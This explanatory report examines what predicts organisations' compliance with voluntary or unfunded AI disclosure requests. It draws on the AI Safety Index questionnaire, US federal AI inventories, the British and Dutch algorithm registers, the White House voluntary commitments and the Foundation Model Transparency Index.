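# What predicts compliance with voluntary, unfunded AI disclosure and self-reporting requests

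## What are these requests, and how is compliance with them measured?

A disclosure request asks an organisation to report facts about itself. In artificial intelligence (AI), these requests usually cover the systems a public body runs, the incidents an organisation's systems have caused, or the safety tests a company carries out before it releases a model. Governments, investors, researchers and campaign groups all make such requests. Most offer no money for answering, and an organisation can often ignore them with little consequence. Anyone who relies on the replies needs a way to judge how complete and accurate they are.

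The questionnaire behind the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is a typical case. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, emailed 34 questions to nine leading AI companies on 20 April 2026. Sixteen concerned whistleblowing, and the rest covered outside safety testing, the companies' internal use of their own models, and their safety teams and plans. No law required the companies to answer, they could skip any question they found difficult or inconvenient, and the institute told them it would publish every response in full. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and the Chinese company Z.ai replied, while Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not.

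Five of the nine companies replied, but not all of them completed the questionnaire. Google DeepMind and Z.ai reported no changes since the previous year and so skipped the whole whistleblowing section, which is nearly half the questionnaire. Meta replied that it had a whistleblowing policy but kept the full text private. Other cells in the published answers are blank. The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify what companies tell it and has to assume that official reports are truthful.

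### What stands behind a request

Requests like this one differ on four features: legal force, funding, penalty and publication.

Some requests have no legal force, such as the institute's questionnaire, while others rest on promises or statute. The Hiroshima AI Process, set up by the G7 group of rich democracies, falls in the middle. It includes a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. According to Brookings, a Washington think tank, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) built a reporting framework to monitor how companies apply the code. The form for the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* marks the question about a respondent's role as "required", but this applies only to those who have chosen to fill in the form.

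A request is unfunded when it comes with no money or staff for the work of answering it, even if the asker offers something else in return. The Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO's *Responsible AI in practice* (2026) draws on a voluntary company survey whose participants each receive a scorecard comparing them with their peers. A compliance officer may well find the scorecard useful, but it does not pay for the staff time needed to answer the survey.

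Penalty means what happens to an organisation that doesn't answer or answers falsely. The European Union's AI Act is at the severe end, with substantial fines for organisations that fail to comply. The institute's questionnaire is near the lenient end. Nobody can compel a company to answer, but it may lose marks for not answering, because a response to the survey is one of the 37 indicators that outside reviewers consider when they grade each company.

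A former employee or a rival can spot a false statement in a company's answers only if they can read it. The Future of Life Institute publishes each company's answers, whereas the Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO share survey data with investors and publish their findings mostly in aggregate.

These features come apart in practice, and nowhere more than in AI use-case inventories, the lists that public bodies publish of the AI systems they use or plan to use. Many inventories rest on law but come with no budget and no sanction. In the United States, for instance, the Trump administration's *Executive Order 13960* (2020) obliges federal agencies to list their AI uses, and Congress later put the duty into statute. Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023), in *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, suggest that agencies may see such requirements as "unfunded mandates" and treat them as checklists.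 They also cite earlier research on agency documents which concluded that a legal requirement without incentives or consequences will not be enough to make agencies disclose. (The duty still stands in late 2026, under a new name. The list that used to cover AI is now the Department of Commerce's *Super Intelligence Use Cases Inventory*, after an executive order of 29 September 2026 changed the term.)

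An official who has no staff for the job and expects no punishment probably treats a duty of this sort much like a polite request, so inventories are useful evidence about voluntary disclosure. They are not purely voluntary, though. Unlike a company that ignores a questionnaire, an agency that ignores the order breaks a rule, and a legislator or auditor may ask about it. If anything, then, poor compliance with an unenforced duty suggests that a bare request to the same bodies would do no better.

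### Counting the answers

The response rate is the share of those asked who return any answer, so a polite acknowledgement and a detailed account of company policy can each count as one response. The World Benchmarking Alliance's *Plugging the AI Transparency Gap* (2025) describes a campaign in which investors pressed 76 companies on ethical AI. Since 2022, 52 of them (68%) had responded "in some way", though the alliance notes that engagement varied widely in intensity, quality and consistency.

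The compliance rate also depends on which companies are counted. Five companies also answered the questionnaire for the previous edition of the safety index (Fortune, 2025), but the rate fell from 63% to 56% because five of eight became five of nine. Sometimes the organisations that disclose least are not counted at all. The Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO aimed to cover 3,000 companies but ended with 2,972 because they excluded firms about which they could find too little information. Excluding 28 companies barely changes a percentage in a sample that size, but the same practice could change the result of a survey of thirty firms.

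A nil return is an answer that says there is nothing to report, as distinct from no answer. NIST, the US standards agency, filed one when it stated that it had no operational AI uses within the scope of the executive order. That scope excludes classified, sensitive and research uses, so a laboratory that does a great deal of AI research can truthfully report none. The US housing department's nil return is harder to accept because, as Lawrence and colleagues point out, an earlier survey of federal agencies had found some relevant uses there. This does not quite prove the return false, since the survey was about three years old and a project can end or fall under an exemption.

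A missing response is even more ambiguous. Lawrence and colleagues note that neither the order nor the official guidance said whether an agency without AI had to file anything, so a missing inventory could mean that the agency had no AI systems or that it made no effort to comply. The Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO record such gaps as "insufficient information" rather than as evidence of absence. This is sensible, but it makes their percentages harder to interpret. They report that 12.4% of companies have a policy to ensure that a human oversees AI systems. The other 87.6% may have no such policy or may just not mention one, and the figure doesn't distinguish between the two.

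Two further measures concern the content of the answers. Coverage is the share of what should be reported that actually is. Accuracy is the share of reported entries that are true and correctly classified. Epidemiologists use a similar pair of measures. CDC's *Updated Guidelines for Evaluating Public Health Surveillance Systems* defines "sensitivity" as the proportion of real cases that a surveillance system detects, and "predictive value positive" as the proportion of reported cases that are real.

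The accuracy of a company's answer can depend on how it interprets the question, as well as on its honesty. One question in the Future of Life Institute survey was whether each company had released the same version of its latest flagship model that it had put through final safety evaluations. Google DeepMind chose the option for companies that had modified the model further and described all the changes in its documentation. It added a note that it had made very minor changes before releasing its 3.1 Pro model, and that the summary in the model card, the document that accompanies a release, had not mentioned them. It explained that it regarded the earlier 3.0 Pro as its last new flagship, and that its report on that model did give the detail. Its answer is correct only if 3.0 Pro counts as the latest flagship, which readers could not tell from the chosen option alone.

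### How much becomes visible

The measures combine into a simple product:

**share of reality made visible = share of relevant items held by those who respond × share of those items they list × share of listed entries that are correct**

In a hypothetical example, a ministry asks 100 public bodies which AI systems they use. The bodies run 250 systems in total. Ninety-five bodies reply, but the five that don't are large and run 50 systems, so the respondents run 200. They list 100 of those 200 and describe 90 of them correctly. The response rate is 95%, but the visible share, meaning the proportion of all 250 systems that the inventory describes correctly, is only 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.36, or 36%.

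The calculation uses the share of *systems* that respondents hold, not the response rate, which is the share of *organisations* that respond. The two can differ greatly. If the five organisations that did not respond had held only one system each, respondents would have held 98% of the total. In the example, coverage is 100 out of 250, or 40%, and accuracy is 90%; multiplying those two gives 36% again.

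If the ministry persuaded the last five bodies to reply, and they listed the same share of their systems as the rest, the visible share would rise from 36% to 45%. If the existing respondents listed 160 of their systems instead of 100, it would reach about 58%. More systems are missing here because of incomplete replies than because of non-response, although non-responders are easier to identify and so are the obvious ones to remind. An inventory can be empty even when the response rate is high. The California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System* (2025) reports that 198 of 204 state agencies responded and none reported a high-risk system.

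Irrelevant entries can distort this calculation. If respondents add 20 ordinary spreadsheets to their lists, 90 of the 120 entries are correct, and accuracy falls to 75% even though the lists include as many real systems as before. The result is still 36% if the analyst counts all 120 entries against the 200 systems held (0.8 × 0.6 × 0.75). The formula also gives every item equal weight. Omitting a chatbot that gives out library opening hours lowers the result as much as omitting a facial recognition system, so a serious assessment would calculate the visible share separately for high-impact systems.

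### Why the true total is usually missing

In practice, nobody knows the true total, which was 250 in the invented example. Governments order inventories largely because they don't have a count. An analyst can add up the replies and entries but can't tell from the replies what was left out. The true total is also somewhat ambiguous, because two honest officials who understand "AI" differently will arrive at different numbers.

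Finding an omission requires comparing the report with evidence the reporter does not control, such as purchasing records or an earlier survey. A single known system missing from an inventory proves that coverage is below 100%, but does not show how far below.

A second list can sometimes be used to estimate how complete an inventory is. Ecologists use the same method to estimate fish populations. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and see what fraction of a later catch is marked. Suppose researchers in the invented country search contracts and court records and find 50 AI systems, of which 20 appear in the official inventory. That suggests the inventory covers 20/50, or 40%, of all systems. If it lists 100 systems, the estimated total is 100/0.4, or 250. The method assumes that being in one list has no bearing on being in the other, which is rarely true of AI systems. A well-known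 system is likely to appear in both the inventory and the researchers' search. This inflates the overlap, so the method overestimates coverage and underestimates the total. For incidents inside a company, there may be no second list.

### What would show a cause

The simplest evidence on why organisations answer comes from comparing those that did with those that did not. In the 2026 safety index, the five companies that returned the questionnaire all scored higher overall than the four that did not, although the lowest scorer among the five, Z.ai (0.88), was only just ahead of Alibaba Cloud (0.87), which did not return it. More careful companies may be more willing to answer. But the reviewers used the answers as evidence when they graded, and answering was itself an indicator, so part of the pattern may come from how the Future of Life Institute built the index.

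The effect of company size is also hard to separate from that of region. The Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO found that companies worth $50 billion or more were nearly twice as likely to report an AI strategy as those worth less than $2 billion. Bigger firms have more staff to write and publish one, but 45% of the large companies have their headquarters in North America, while half of the small ones are based in Asia. Some of the difference could therefore come from regional laws and reporting customs.

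Comparing the same organisations before and after a change removes those fixed differences, but not the effects of whatever else happened in the meantime. The World Benchmarking Alliance saw a clear rise in published AI principles among the companies its investors had approached, but says only that the rise correlated with the investors' efforts. After Lawrence and colleagues released their findings on the US inventories in December 2022, eight agencies posted an inventory or an explanation. Embarrassment and a statute that Congress had recently passed are both plausible reasons. Lawrence and colleagues point to the White House, whose budget office has particular authority over nearly all the agencies that posted an inventory. Comparison with similar organisations that the change did not affect would help to separate these explanations, but there may be no such group when a law applies to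 everyone at once.

An experiment deals with both problems by assigning treatments at random. The asker randomly selects some organisations to receive a payment, a reminder or a warning, and compares their answers with those of the rest. On average the two groups differ in nothing else, so a gap larger than chance would be likely to produce is evidence that the particular treatment worked for that kind of organisation. Chance is hard to rule out for frontier AI companies, the developers of the most capable general-purpose models, because there are so few of them. Suppose the institute had randomly selected five of its nine companies for a personal telephone call, and four of those five had responded to its request, compared with one of the other four. If the calls had made no difference and the same five companies would have responded anyway, random selection would still produce a split at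 least that favourable to the calls one time in six. Experiments on taxpayers or hospitals can recruit enough subjects to rule out chance, but anyone applying their results to AI companies has to judge whether those companies respond, or stay silent, for the same reasons.

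## How many government bodies publish the AI systems they use?

There are far more public bodies than frontier AI companies, so researchers can count their responses and compare groups. The United States, Britain and the Netherlands have each asked public bodies to publish lists of their AI systems or algorithms. Most US agencies published nothing at first, and the British scheme received about six entries in its first two and a half years. Participation has since grown in all three countries, but the number of bodies taking part is a poor indicator of how much they disclose.

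### The first American inventories

President Trump signed Executive Order 13960 in December 2020, about six weeks before he left office. Agencies had to prepare their inventories every year, share them with one another and publish them. The armed forces, the intelligence agencies and independent regulators were exempt. A council of the agencies' chief information officers issued guidance in autumn 2021 and set a deadline of March 2022. Congress then passed a statute, the Advancing American AI Act, in December 2022 as part of the annual defence bill.

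The Biden administration added questions about risk. Trump revoked Biden's main AI order when he returned to office in 2025, but Memo M-25-21, which the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued that April, kept the annual inventory requirement. Lawrence and colleagues point out that agencies may put little effort into an order from a departing president if they expect his successor to drop it, but by 2025 no official could reasonably expect the inventory to go away.

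Lawrence and colleagues checked compliance in October and November 2022, at least seven months after the deadline. They removed exempt agencies from a directory of 278 federal agencies, which left 220. For each one, they tried the web address that the guidance recommended, a general web search, a search of the agency's own site and the document library at AI.gov. They also counted an agency as compliant if its parent department's inventory included its systems. The Federal Aviation Administration, for instance, would not have needed its own inventory if the transportation department's had covered its systems.

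Most agencies had still published nothing:

| Group of agencies | Number in group | No inventory | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All agencies potentially covered | 220 | 168 | 76% |
| More than 400 employees | 125 | 78 | 62% |
| Known to use AI | 49 | 23 | 47% |

The last row uses the earlier survey that cast doubt on the housing department's nil return. That survey covered the 142 most significant federal bodies and recorded which had used or tried machine learning by 2019. Lawrence and colleagues accepted the nil return when they counted the two larger groups, but the department is one of the 23 in the last row.

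The groups are nested, so subtraction gives the rates for agencies in one row but not the next. Of the 95 agencies with 400 employees or fewer, 90 (95%) published nothing. Of the 76 larger agencies with no known AI use, about 74% published nothing. Larger agencies and agencies known to use AI were therefore more likely to publish.

Small agencies may lack the staff to comply, but these numbers can't prove it. A small agency may have been silent simply because it had no AI to report. The best test would compare small and large agencies that use AI, but that isn't possible because the earlier survey did not cover the small ones. Large departments probably also get more attention from the White House, which could prompt them to publish whether or not they have staff to spare.

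The 47% figure is stronger evidence of noncompliance than the 76% figure, because a lack of AI doesn't easily explain it. Abandoned projects and exemptions may excuse some of those 23 agencies, but are unlikely to excuse all of them. The earlier survey also defined AI more narrowly than the executive order did, so probably more than 49 agencies had something to list. The results are similar for whole departments. Of 78 parent bodies, 61 (78%) had no inventory, including about half of the large ones known to use AI.

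Even departments that published an inventory could leave out most of their offices. The energy department listed 45 uses, all from three offices, and one of those offices supplied 34 of them. Its fossil energy office supplied none, although it said in 2020 that it had more than 60 AI projects. Some of those were probably research, which the order exempts. But Lawrence and colleagues found that each of the three offices named a single contact for all its entries, and they suspect that the other offices had never made anyone responsible for compiling entries. Similarly, 55 of the interior department's 65 entries came from the Geological Survey.

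Inventories sometimes omitted systems that agencies had already made public. Customs and Border Protection uses facial recognition to check travellers entering and leaving the country. The system was missing from its department's inventory, even though the agency had published six privacy assessments of its border biometrics and built a public website about them. Poor coordination between the people who write privacy assessments and the people who compile inventories therefore seems a likelier explanation than secrecy. By contrast, the weather and oceans agency NOAA listed 36 uses. Lawrence and colleagues suggest that it may have wanted to show the public why its AI work deserved more funding, which it did receive.

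### What the 2025 inventory adds

The number of federal agencies that reported AI uses rose from 21 in 2023 to 41 in 2025, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). The number of reporting agencies with more than 15,000 employees stayed at 13, so the growth came from smaller ones. Mid-sized agencies increased in number from eight to 17, and those with fewer than 1,000 employees from none to 11.

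These newcomers raised the response rate far more than they increased what the public can learn about government AI. The 11 small agencies made up more than a quarter of the 41 agencies in the inventory but listed only 60 uses, or 2% of its entries. The large agencies listed an average of 211 uses each, and five of them accounted for more than half of the total. If one large department overlooked a few of its offices, the inventory could easily miss more systems than all the small agencies listed.

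*Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025*, an article in the trade magazine Government Executive, gives a 2025 total of 3,611 uses and counts 56 submitting agencies, not 41. The other 15 may have reported that they had no uses.

Published figures for growth since 2024 also differ. Government Executive reports an increase of 105%, whereas Brookings reports 69% and FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* gives nearly the same figure. The 2025 totals match at 3,611 uses, so the difference must come from the 2024 baseline. Government Executive starts from 1,757 uses. Brookings says that 351 risky uses made up 16.5% of the 2024 inventory, which implies a baseline of about 2,130 and growth of about 70%. The smaller baseline is probably an early tally, taken before some agencies had filed or revised their lists. If so, 70% is the better figure, because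 the higher one counts late 2024 entries as new in 2025.

Even 70% overstates how fast the government's use of AI grew, because OMB had clarified its reporting guidance and NASA's entries jumped from 18 to 425 without any major change in its use of AI. Valerie Wirtschafter, a Brookings fellow who analysed the data, told FedScoop that the increase probably came from both better reporting and new systems, as well as from NASA's jump.

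The total of 3,611 also differs from the number of AI systems in use across the government. About 9% of the entries describe systems that agencies had already retired. Where agencies gave a stage of development, nearly 60% of the uses were pilots or had not yet reached the pilot stage. However, the total leaves out the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies, and any AI deployed through the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting unit that Trump set up in 2025.

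The lists also came late. Agencies originally had until 2 December 2025 to publish, but the administration moved the deadline to 28 January 2026, citing a 43-day government shutdown. OMB's combined file was complete in mid-April. Some agencies changed their entries that month, when they faced a deadline to manage the risks of certain high-impact systems or stop using them.

A shutdown is a fair excuse for a late inventory, but agencies also missed a deadline the day before it began. They had to publish plans for complying with the OMB memo by 30 September. FedScoop's *Here's how federal agencies say they're tackling AI use under Trump* found only about 20 plans. For nine of the roughly two dozen major agencies, it found neither a plan nor the AI strategy that the memo also required. Compliance with an earlier Trump order, which required regulators to post plans for overseeing AI by May 2021,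 was even worse. Eighteen months after that deadline, Lawrence and colleagues found plans from only five of 41 agencies, and the energy department's plan had "None" in every section.

Missing information may be a more lasting problem than late entries, which do eventually arrive. OMB requires agencies to say how they test and monitor high-impact systems, and how people can appeal against decisions. Brookings found that more than 85% of the entries for high-impact systems in operation lacked some of the required information about managing risk. More than half of all entries give no details about how the system was developed. Some agencies also fail to keep the permanent ID numbers that let readers follow a system from one year to the next, even if its name changes.

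Some entries have become less informative. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI rules, told FedScoop that the Department of Veterans Affairs had published more in 2024 about how it protected veterans from inappropriate uses. She acknowledged that the department may still take the same precautions without describing them. But it runs 215 of the 445 systems that agencies label high-impact, so the lack of detail in its entries leaves a large gap in public information about those systems.

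### Britain before and after the mandate

The UK launched the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard as a voluntary scheme in November 2021. It consists of a template for describing an algorithmic tool and a public repository of completed records. On 6 February 2024 the government made it mandatory for central departments, through policy rather than statute.

In May 2025, the Government Digital Service's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025), written by the central team that runs the scheme, reported that the repository had gained 53 records in 12 months and now held 59. Public bodies had published the other six over the previous two and a half years, so the rate rose from about one record every five months to more than four a month.

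The repository has continued to grow. *Designing transparency for government AI*, a 2026 article on the OECD's AI policy site, reports 125 records. By August 2026, Tesseract Academy had collected every record from the government's website, GOV.UK, and counted 136 from 73 public bodies.

The mandate is probably responsible for much of this, but it took time and was not the only cause. The team began a phased rollout in March 2024, but the government did not publish the policy defining which bodies and tools the mandate covered until December. A UK government press release announced a batch of new records the same month. In February 2026, a minister still described the rollout as phased, according to Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026).

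Ten of the 36 records that the team published in the months before May 2025 came from local councils and devolved administrations, which the mandate doesn't cover. Camden Council in London, for example, described a tool that helps it find and support tenants who are falling behind on their rent. A duty on central departments can't directly explain such records, although the publicity around it might have helped. Public bodies were probably also using more AI by then, so they would have had more to report even under the old rules.

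The central team also asked each organisation to map its algorithmic tools and complete a record for every tool that deals directly with the public or has a significant influence on decisions that affect them. After publishing more than 50 records, the team rewrote the template's prompts so that officials would spend less time redrafting. In July 2025 the Government Digital Service started a campaign of tailored sessions to help public bodies find their tools and write the records. This gave departments practical help, though not funding, so the British figures can't show what a mandate would have achieved without any help.

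By the end of 2025, departments had published records for all the in-scope tools they had identified as of March that year. This doesn't account for tools that departments overlooked, didn't recognise as in scope, or introduced after March. The Government Digital Service therefore overstates the records' coverage when it says they give it "a full picture" of how central government services use data and algorithms.

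The commitment also left out arm's-length bodies, the public organisations that work at some distance from ministers and deliver many everyday services, although the mandate covers those that serve the public directly, according to the Government Digital Service's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard Hub*. The standard is still a recommendation for councils and the rest of the public sector.

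The gap between Britain's 136 records and the 3,611 American entries is not evidence that Britain is less open. The British scheme covers only tools that affect the public in certain ways, whereas many of the American entries describe back-office tools. The countries also differ in the size of their governments and in how much they ask about each system. It is more useful to compare Britain before and after 2024.

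### Two Dutch requests to the same organisations

The Netherlands allows a cleaner comparison because the same organisations received two different requests. One came from the national audit office, the Netherlands Court of Audit, which chose 70 government organisations for their impact on citizens and businesses. It asked each one to list the AI systems it was using and any it had experimented with in the past five years, and published the results in *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid* (2024).

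All 70 replied. Three ministries answered jointly for their core departments, so the Court of Audit counted 69 organisations in total. Forty said they used AI, and 15 were only experimenting. The other 14 reported no experience with AI, an explicit nil return that was usually missing from the first American inventories. The organisations named 433 systems, of which 120 were in use, 167 were current experiments, 141 had ended and five had an unknown status.

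The other request was to list systems in the Algorithm Register, a public website where Dutch government organisations describe their algorithms. Only 22 of the 433 systems (5%) appeared there.

This does not mean that the organisations broke the rules in 95% of cases, because neither registration deadline had passed. National policy gave them until the end of 2025 to register AI systems with a significant impact. The EU's AI Act, as the Court of Audit described it at the time, gave them until 2026 to register the high-risk systems they used. Many of the other systems did not have to be registered at all. Still, the register gave a very limited view of government AI. Even if all 22 registered systems had been among the 120 in use, the register would have covered only 18% of the systems in use.

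The same organisations had told the Court of Audit about nearly 20 times as many systems as they had described to the public. Their size, budgets and culture were the same in both cases, so the explanation must lie in the requests. The Court has legal powers to obtain information from the government. It approached a fixed list of organisations and contacted those that had left columns empty in their forms. It also published most of the answers as totals, so officials did not have to defend each system in public. For the register, organisations are asked to describe every algorithm publicly, and in 2024 the deadlines were still more than a year away. The comparison doesn't show which of these differences mattered most.

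The list of 433 systems may also be incomplete. The Court of Audit did not check whether the answers were correct or complete, and organisations answering honestly could still have left out systems they didn't know they had. One organisation worried that it could acquire AI without knowing, because suppliers increasingly build it into ordinary software. A few others were not sure whether they were using systems that European law would ban from February 2025.

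The register has grown since then. According to the Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026), it held 1,034 descriptions in July 2025 and 1,450 on 5 June 2026. It grew fastest just before the deadline for systems with a significant impact. Organisations added about 63 descriptions a month from September to December 2025, with a peak of 81 in December, but an average of only 27 a month from January to May 2026. It looks as though the deadline encouraged organisations to publish and the urgency faded afterwards, although one deadline isn't much evidence.

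The total can't be compared with the 433 systems that the auditors found, because the register also includes simpler algorithms that are not AI. More than half of the descriptions (757) are in a category for "other algorithms". The two priority categories contain 653 descriptions of algorithms with a significant impact and 41 of high-risk AI systems. It is unknown how many algorithms in these two categories organisations have left out of the register.

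Register membership is a poor measure of how many municipalities publish their algorithms. By June 2026, just under 200 of the 342 municipalities had published at least one description, almost 90 had joined without publishing any, and almost 60 had not joined. Counting members would give a participation rate of more than 80%, but fewer than 60% of municipalities had disclosed an algorithm.

Larger cities tend to publish more algorithm descriptions. Amsterdam had published 69, Utrecht 45 and The Hague 43. But Zwolle and Zoetermeer, each with well over 100,000 inhabitants, had published none, while the island of Schiermonnikoog, with fewer than 1,000, had published one. The dashboard labels Zwolle "has not published anything yet", so readers can't tell from the label whether the city has any algorithms to describe. Publication also varies widely by type of organisation. Eleven of the 12 provinces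 had published something, compared with two of the 25 regional public health services.

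## How much do AI companies disclose when disclosure is voluntary?

Most of what AI companies disclose about their models depends on promises or goodwill. Researchers have tested both, by checking what companies publish after making a promise and by asking companies directly for information. On the main scorecards, average scores have ranged from 37% to 58% of the available points, and individual companies' scores from 12% to 95%.

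### Promises to the White House

In July 2023, seven companies made eight voluntary commitments on generative AI to the Biden administration. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They promised, among other things, to have testers attack their models in search of dangerous behaviour (known as red-teaming) and to report publicly on what their models can and can't do. They also promised to protect their model weights, the learned numbers that a thief could use to run a copy of the model. The White House set up no way of checking whether the companies kept these promises.

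Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, looked for public evidence that the 16 companies had kept their eight commitments. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on the original wording. A company earned a point if its own public documents were enough to show that it had done what the indicator described, and no point if the documents were too thin or the researchers found none. The researchers excluded press reports, leaks and outside analysis, and considered only material available by the end of 2024.

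Many of the promises were too vague to score easily. Companies had committed to "protecting children", for example, without saying what would count. Two researchers scored every company separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 decisions (76%), and the whole team discussed the rest. Where a company's record was mixed, they gave it the benefit of the doubt. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

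The average company earned just over half the points. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 out of 30 (83%), and Apple scored lowest, with four (13%). The company scores in the paper's text average 52.5%. Wang and colleagues give 54% in the published version's abstract, apparently because the text and tables differ on a few scores, notably Palantir's.

Only one of the eight commitments called for public reporting, and the 16 companies averaged 64% on it. All of them described their models' capabilities, but only five published safety evaluations. Even OpenAI lost a point for not reporting its flagship model's limitations.

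The highest average, 92%, was for labelling AI-generated audio and images. This is misleading because eight of the 16 companies made no models that produce audio or images but still received full marks, worth four points out of 30.

Model weight security had the lowest average, at 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. (Palantir has full marks in one table, which would raise the average to 23%, but is listed among the zeros in the text.) Some of the zeros are uninformative because the White House asked much the same of every signatory, including companies that largely don't develop models. Companies that do develop models may also have good reasons not to describe their defences publicly.

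### Which signatories scored well

The six highest scorers, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, were also the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for companies that develop the most advanced models. They averaged 74%, compared with about 40% for the other ten companies. Companies that signed in July 2023 also did better than those that signed in September, averaging 69% compared with 45%.

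These two patterns overlap almost completely, because the seven companies that signed in July were the six forum members and Inflection. Inflection scored 37%, below the average for the companies that signed later. Early signing by itself doesn't seem to have made much difference, although one company is weak evidence.

Forum membership might have raised companies' scores directly. The forum has published technical reports that are partly meant to help companies comply with voluntary commitments. The researchers also awarded the point for one indicator, on sharing information about risks, largely on the basis of membership. But that was one point out of 30, so it accounts for only about three percentage points of a gap of more than 30.

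Company size doesn't explain the scores well. Apple and Nvidia, among the most valuable companies in the world, scored 13% and 50%, while Anthropic, which was far smaller in 2024, scored 80%. Apple's low score may be partly because it had only five months between signing and the cut-off date, while the others had at least 15.

The type of product explains more. The commitments were written with powerful general-purpose models in mind, which the forum's members build. A business that mainly uses other companies' models has less red-teaming to describe. But Cohere (43%) and Stability AI (37%) develop their own models and still scored far below the forum members. The leading developers probably also had more policy staff and faced more questions about safety, but a study of only 16 companies can't separate these influences.

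### Asking for a hundred facts

The Foundation Model Transparency Index covers much more than the White House commitments. Researchers at Stanford, MIT, Princeton and other universities score developers of foundation models (large general-purpose models that companies build other products on) using 100 indicators worth one point each. The indicators cover the data and computing power behind a company's flagship model, the model itself, and how people use it after release.

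| Edition | Who compiled the information | Companies scored | Average | Top score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | The researchers | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | The companies | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | Seven companies, and the researchers for six others | 13 | 41 | 95 |

For the first edition, the researchers searched public documents and let companies contest their scores. In 2024 they asked companies to write their own reports, and 14 of the 19 they approached did so. This change caused much of the rise in the average score. Companies published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators, according to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025). Some of it was easy to provide, such as a statement that a company had not used human workers to create training data. Companies apparently hadn't published this information before because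 nobody had asked them in a way that required an answer.

For the third request, in April 2025, the researchers contacted 23 companies, and seven agreed to write reports: AI21 Labs, Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, OpenAI and Writer. All seven had taken part the year before. The share of companies agreeing to report fell from 74% to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

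Stability AI and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) never replied to the request to take part in the index, and Adobe, Apple, Baidu, Cohere, Microsoft, Nvidia and 01.AI declined. One company said it didn't see itself as an AI developer, another that this kind of transparency was not appropriate for companies that sell to businesses, and a third that its team was too busy. The third reason is plausible, because companies had four to six weeks to gather answers on 100 indicators from different internal teams. Six of these nine companies had signed the White House commitments, including the one on public reporting. Declining didn't break that commitment, because the index covers much more than the commitments did.

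The researchers scored Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI without the companies' help because they were too important to leave out. The six averaged 25 points. Ten other companies got no score, which probably makes the industry look more open than it is. If those ten had also averaged 25, the average for all 23 companies would be about 34, compared with 41 for the 13 that were scored.

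No 2026 edition seems to have appeared yet.

### Why the average fell in 2025

The fall from 58 to 41 looks like a sharp retreat from openness. Stanford University (2025) reported it with a reminder that the criteria had changed, and the list of companies had changed too. The published scores allow a rough breakdown:

| Reason for the fall | Points |
|---|---|
| Nine companies scored in both years did worse on average | 5–6 |
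| Four low-scoring companies joined the index | about 8.5 |
| Five companies with above-average scores left it | about 3 |

Most of the fall therefore came from changes in which companies were scored. The four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5. They might have done better on the old indicators, so the breakdown isn't exact, but the typical company clearly did not become 17 points less open in a year.

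The harder indicators can help explain the five or six points the returning companies lost. Of the 100 indicators, nine stayed the same, 36 were adapted from old ones, and 55 were new. In earlier editions, a company could earn a point with almost any clear description of what its model could do, but in 2025 it had to list the capabilities it had specifically trained the model to have. Other changes made points easier to earn. Companies now had to name only their five largest sources of each kind of data, and they could get credit for saying which supplier held a figure they lacked.

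Wan and colleagues do not estimate how many points companies lost because of the new indicators. The average also combines large gains and large losses. Seven of the nine returning companies lost points, but IBM gained 31 and Writer gained 16, so a company that wanted to meet the stricter standard could do so.

Some of the decline was real, because companies withheld facts they had disclosed a year earlier. AI21 Labs said in 2024 it had trained its model on 1.2 trillion tokens (fragments of text), but gave no figure in 2025. OpenAI stopped naming the company that supplied its computing power. Meta still named the type of chip it had used but no longer said how many.

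### IBM, Meta and Mistral

IBM rose from 64 points to 95, the highest score in any edition. It earned every available point for describing how it built its model, and it was the only company to name its sources of licensed data. It also disclosed that one of its Granite models cost about $10 million to develop. That model is small by industry standards, so the figure may be less sensitive than it would be for a company at the frontier. The models that outside experts think used the most computing power come from the developers that disclose the least about how much they used.

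Meta's score on the index fell from 60 to 31, although the company wrote its own report in both years. It lost points in all three parts of the index and published no technical report for Llama 4, its flagship model. Meta and IBM would count equally in a tally of responses, although IBM disclosed three times as much.

Mistral's score fell from 55 to 18, the largest drop of any company. In 2024 it submitted a report on Mistral 7B, a model whose weights anyone could download. In 2025 it submitted nothing, and the researchers scored Medium 3, whose weights it keeps private. Mistral earned no points for describing how it built Medium 3. The drop reflects the change of model and Mistral's refusal to report, as well as any change in its general attitude to openness.

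Refusing to report probably lowered companies' scores a great deal. Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points, more than twice the average for those that did not. Writing a report may bring out unpublished information, or open companies may be more willing to write one. To test this, Wan and colleagues compared scores on six indicators for which the evidence has to be public anyway, such as terms of use. Companies that reported earned an average of 4.6 of those six points, and the others earned 3.5. The companies that reported were therefore more open to begin with, but this gap is proportionally too small to explain the whole difference in overall scores.

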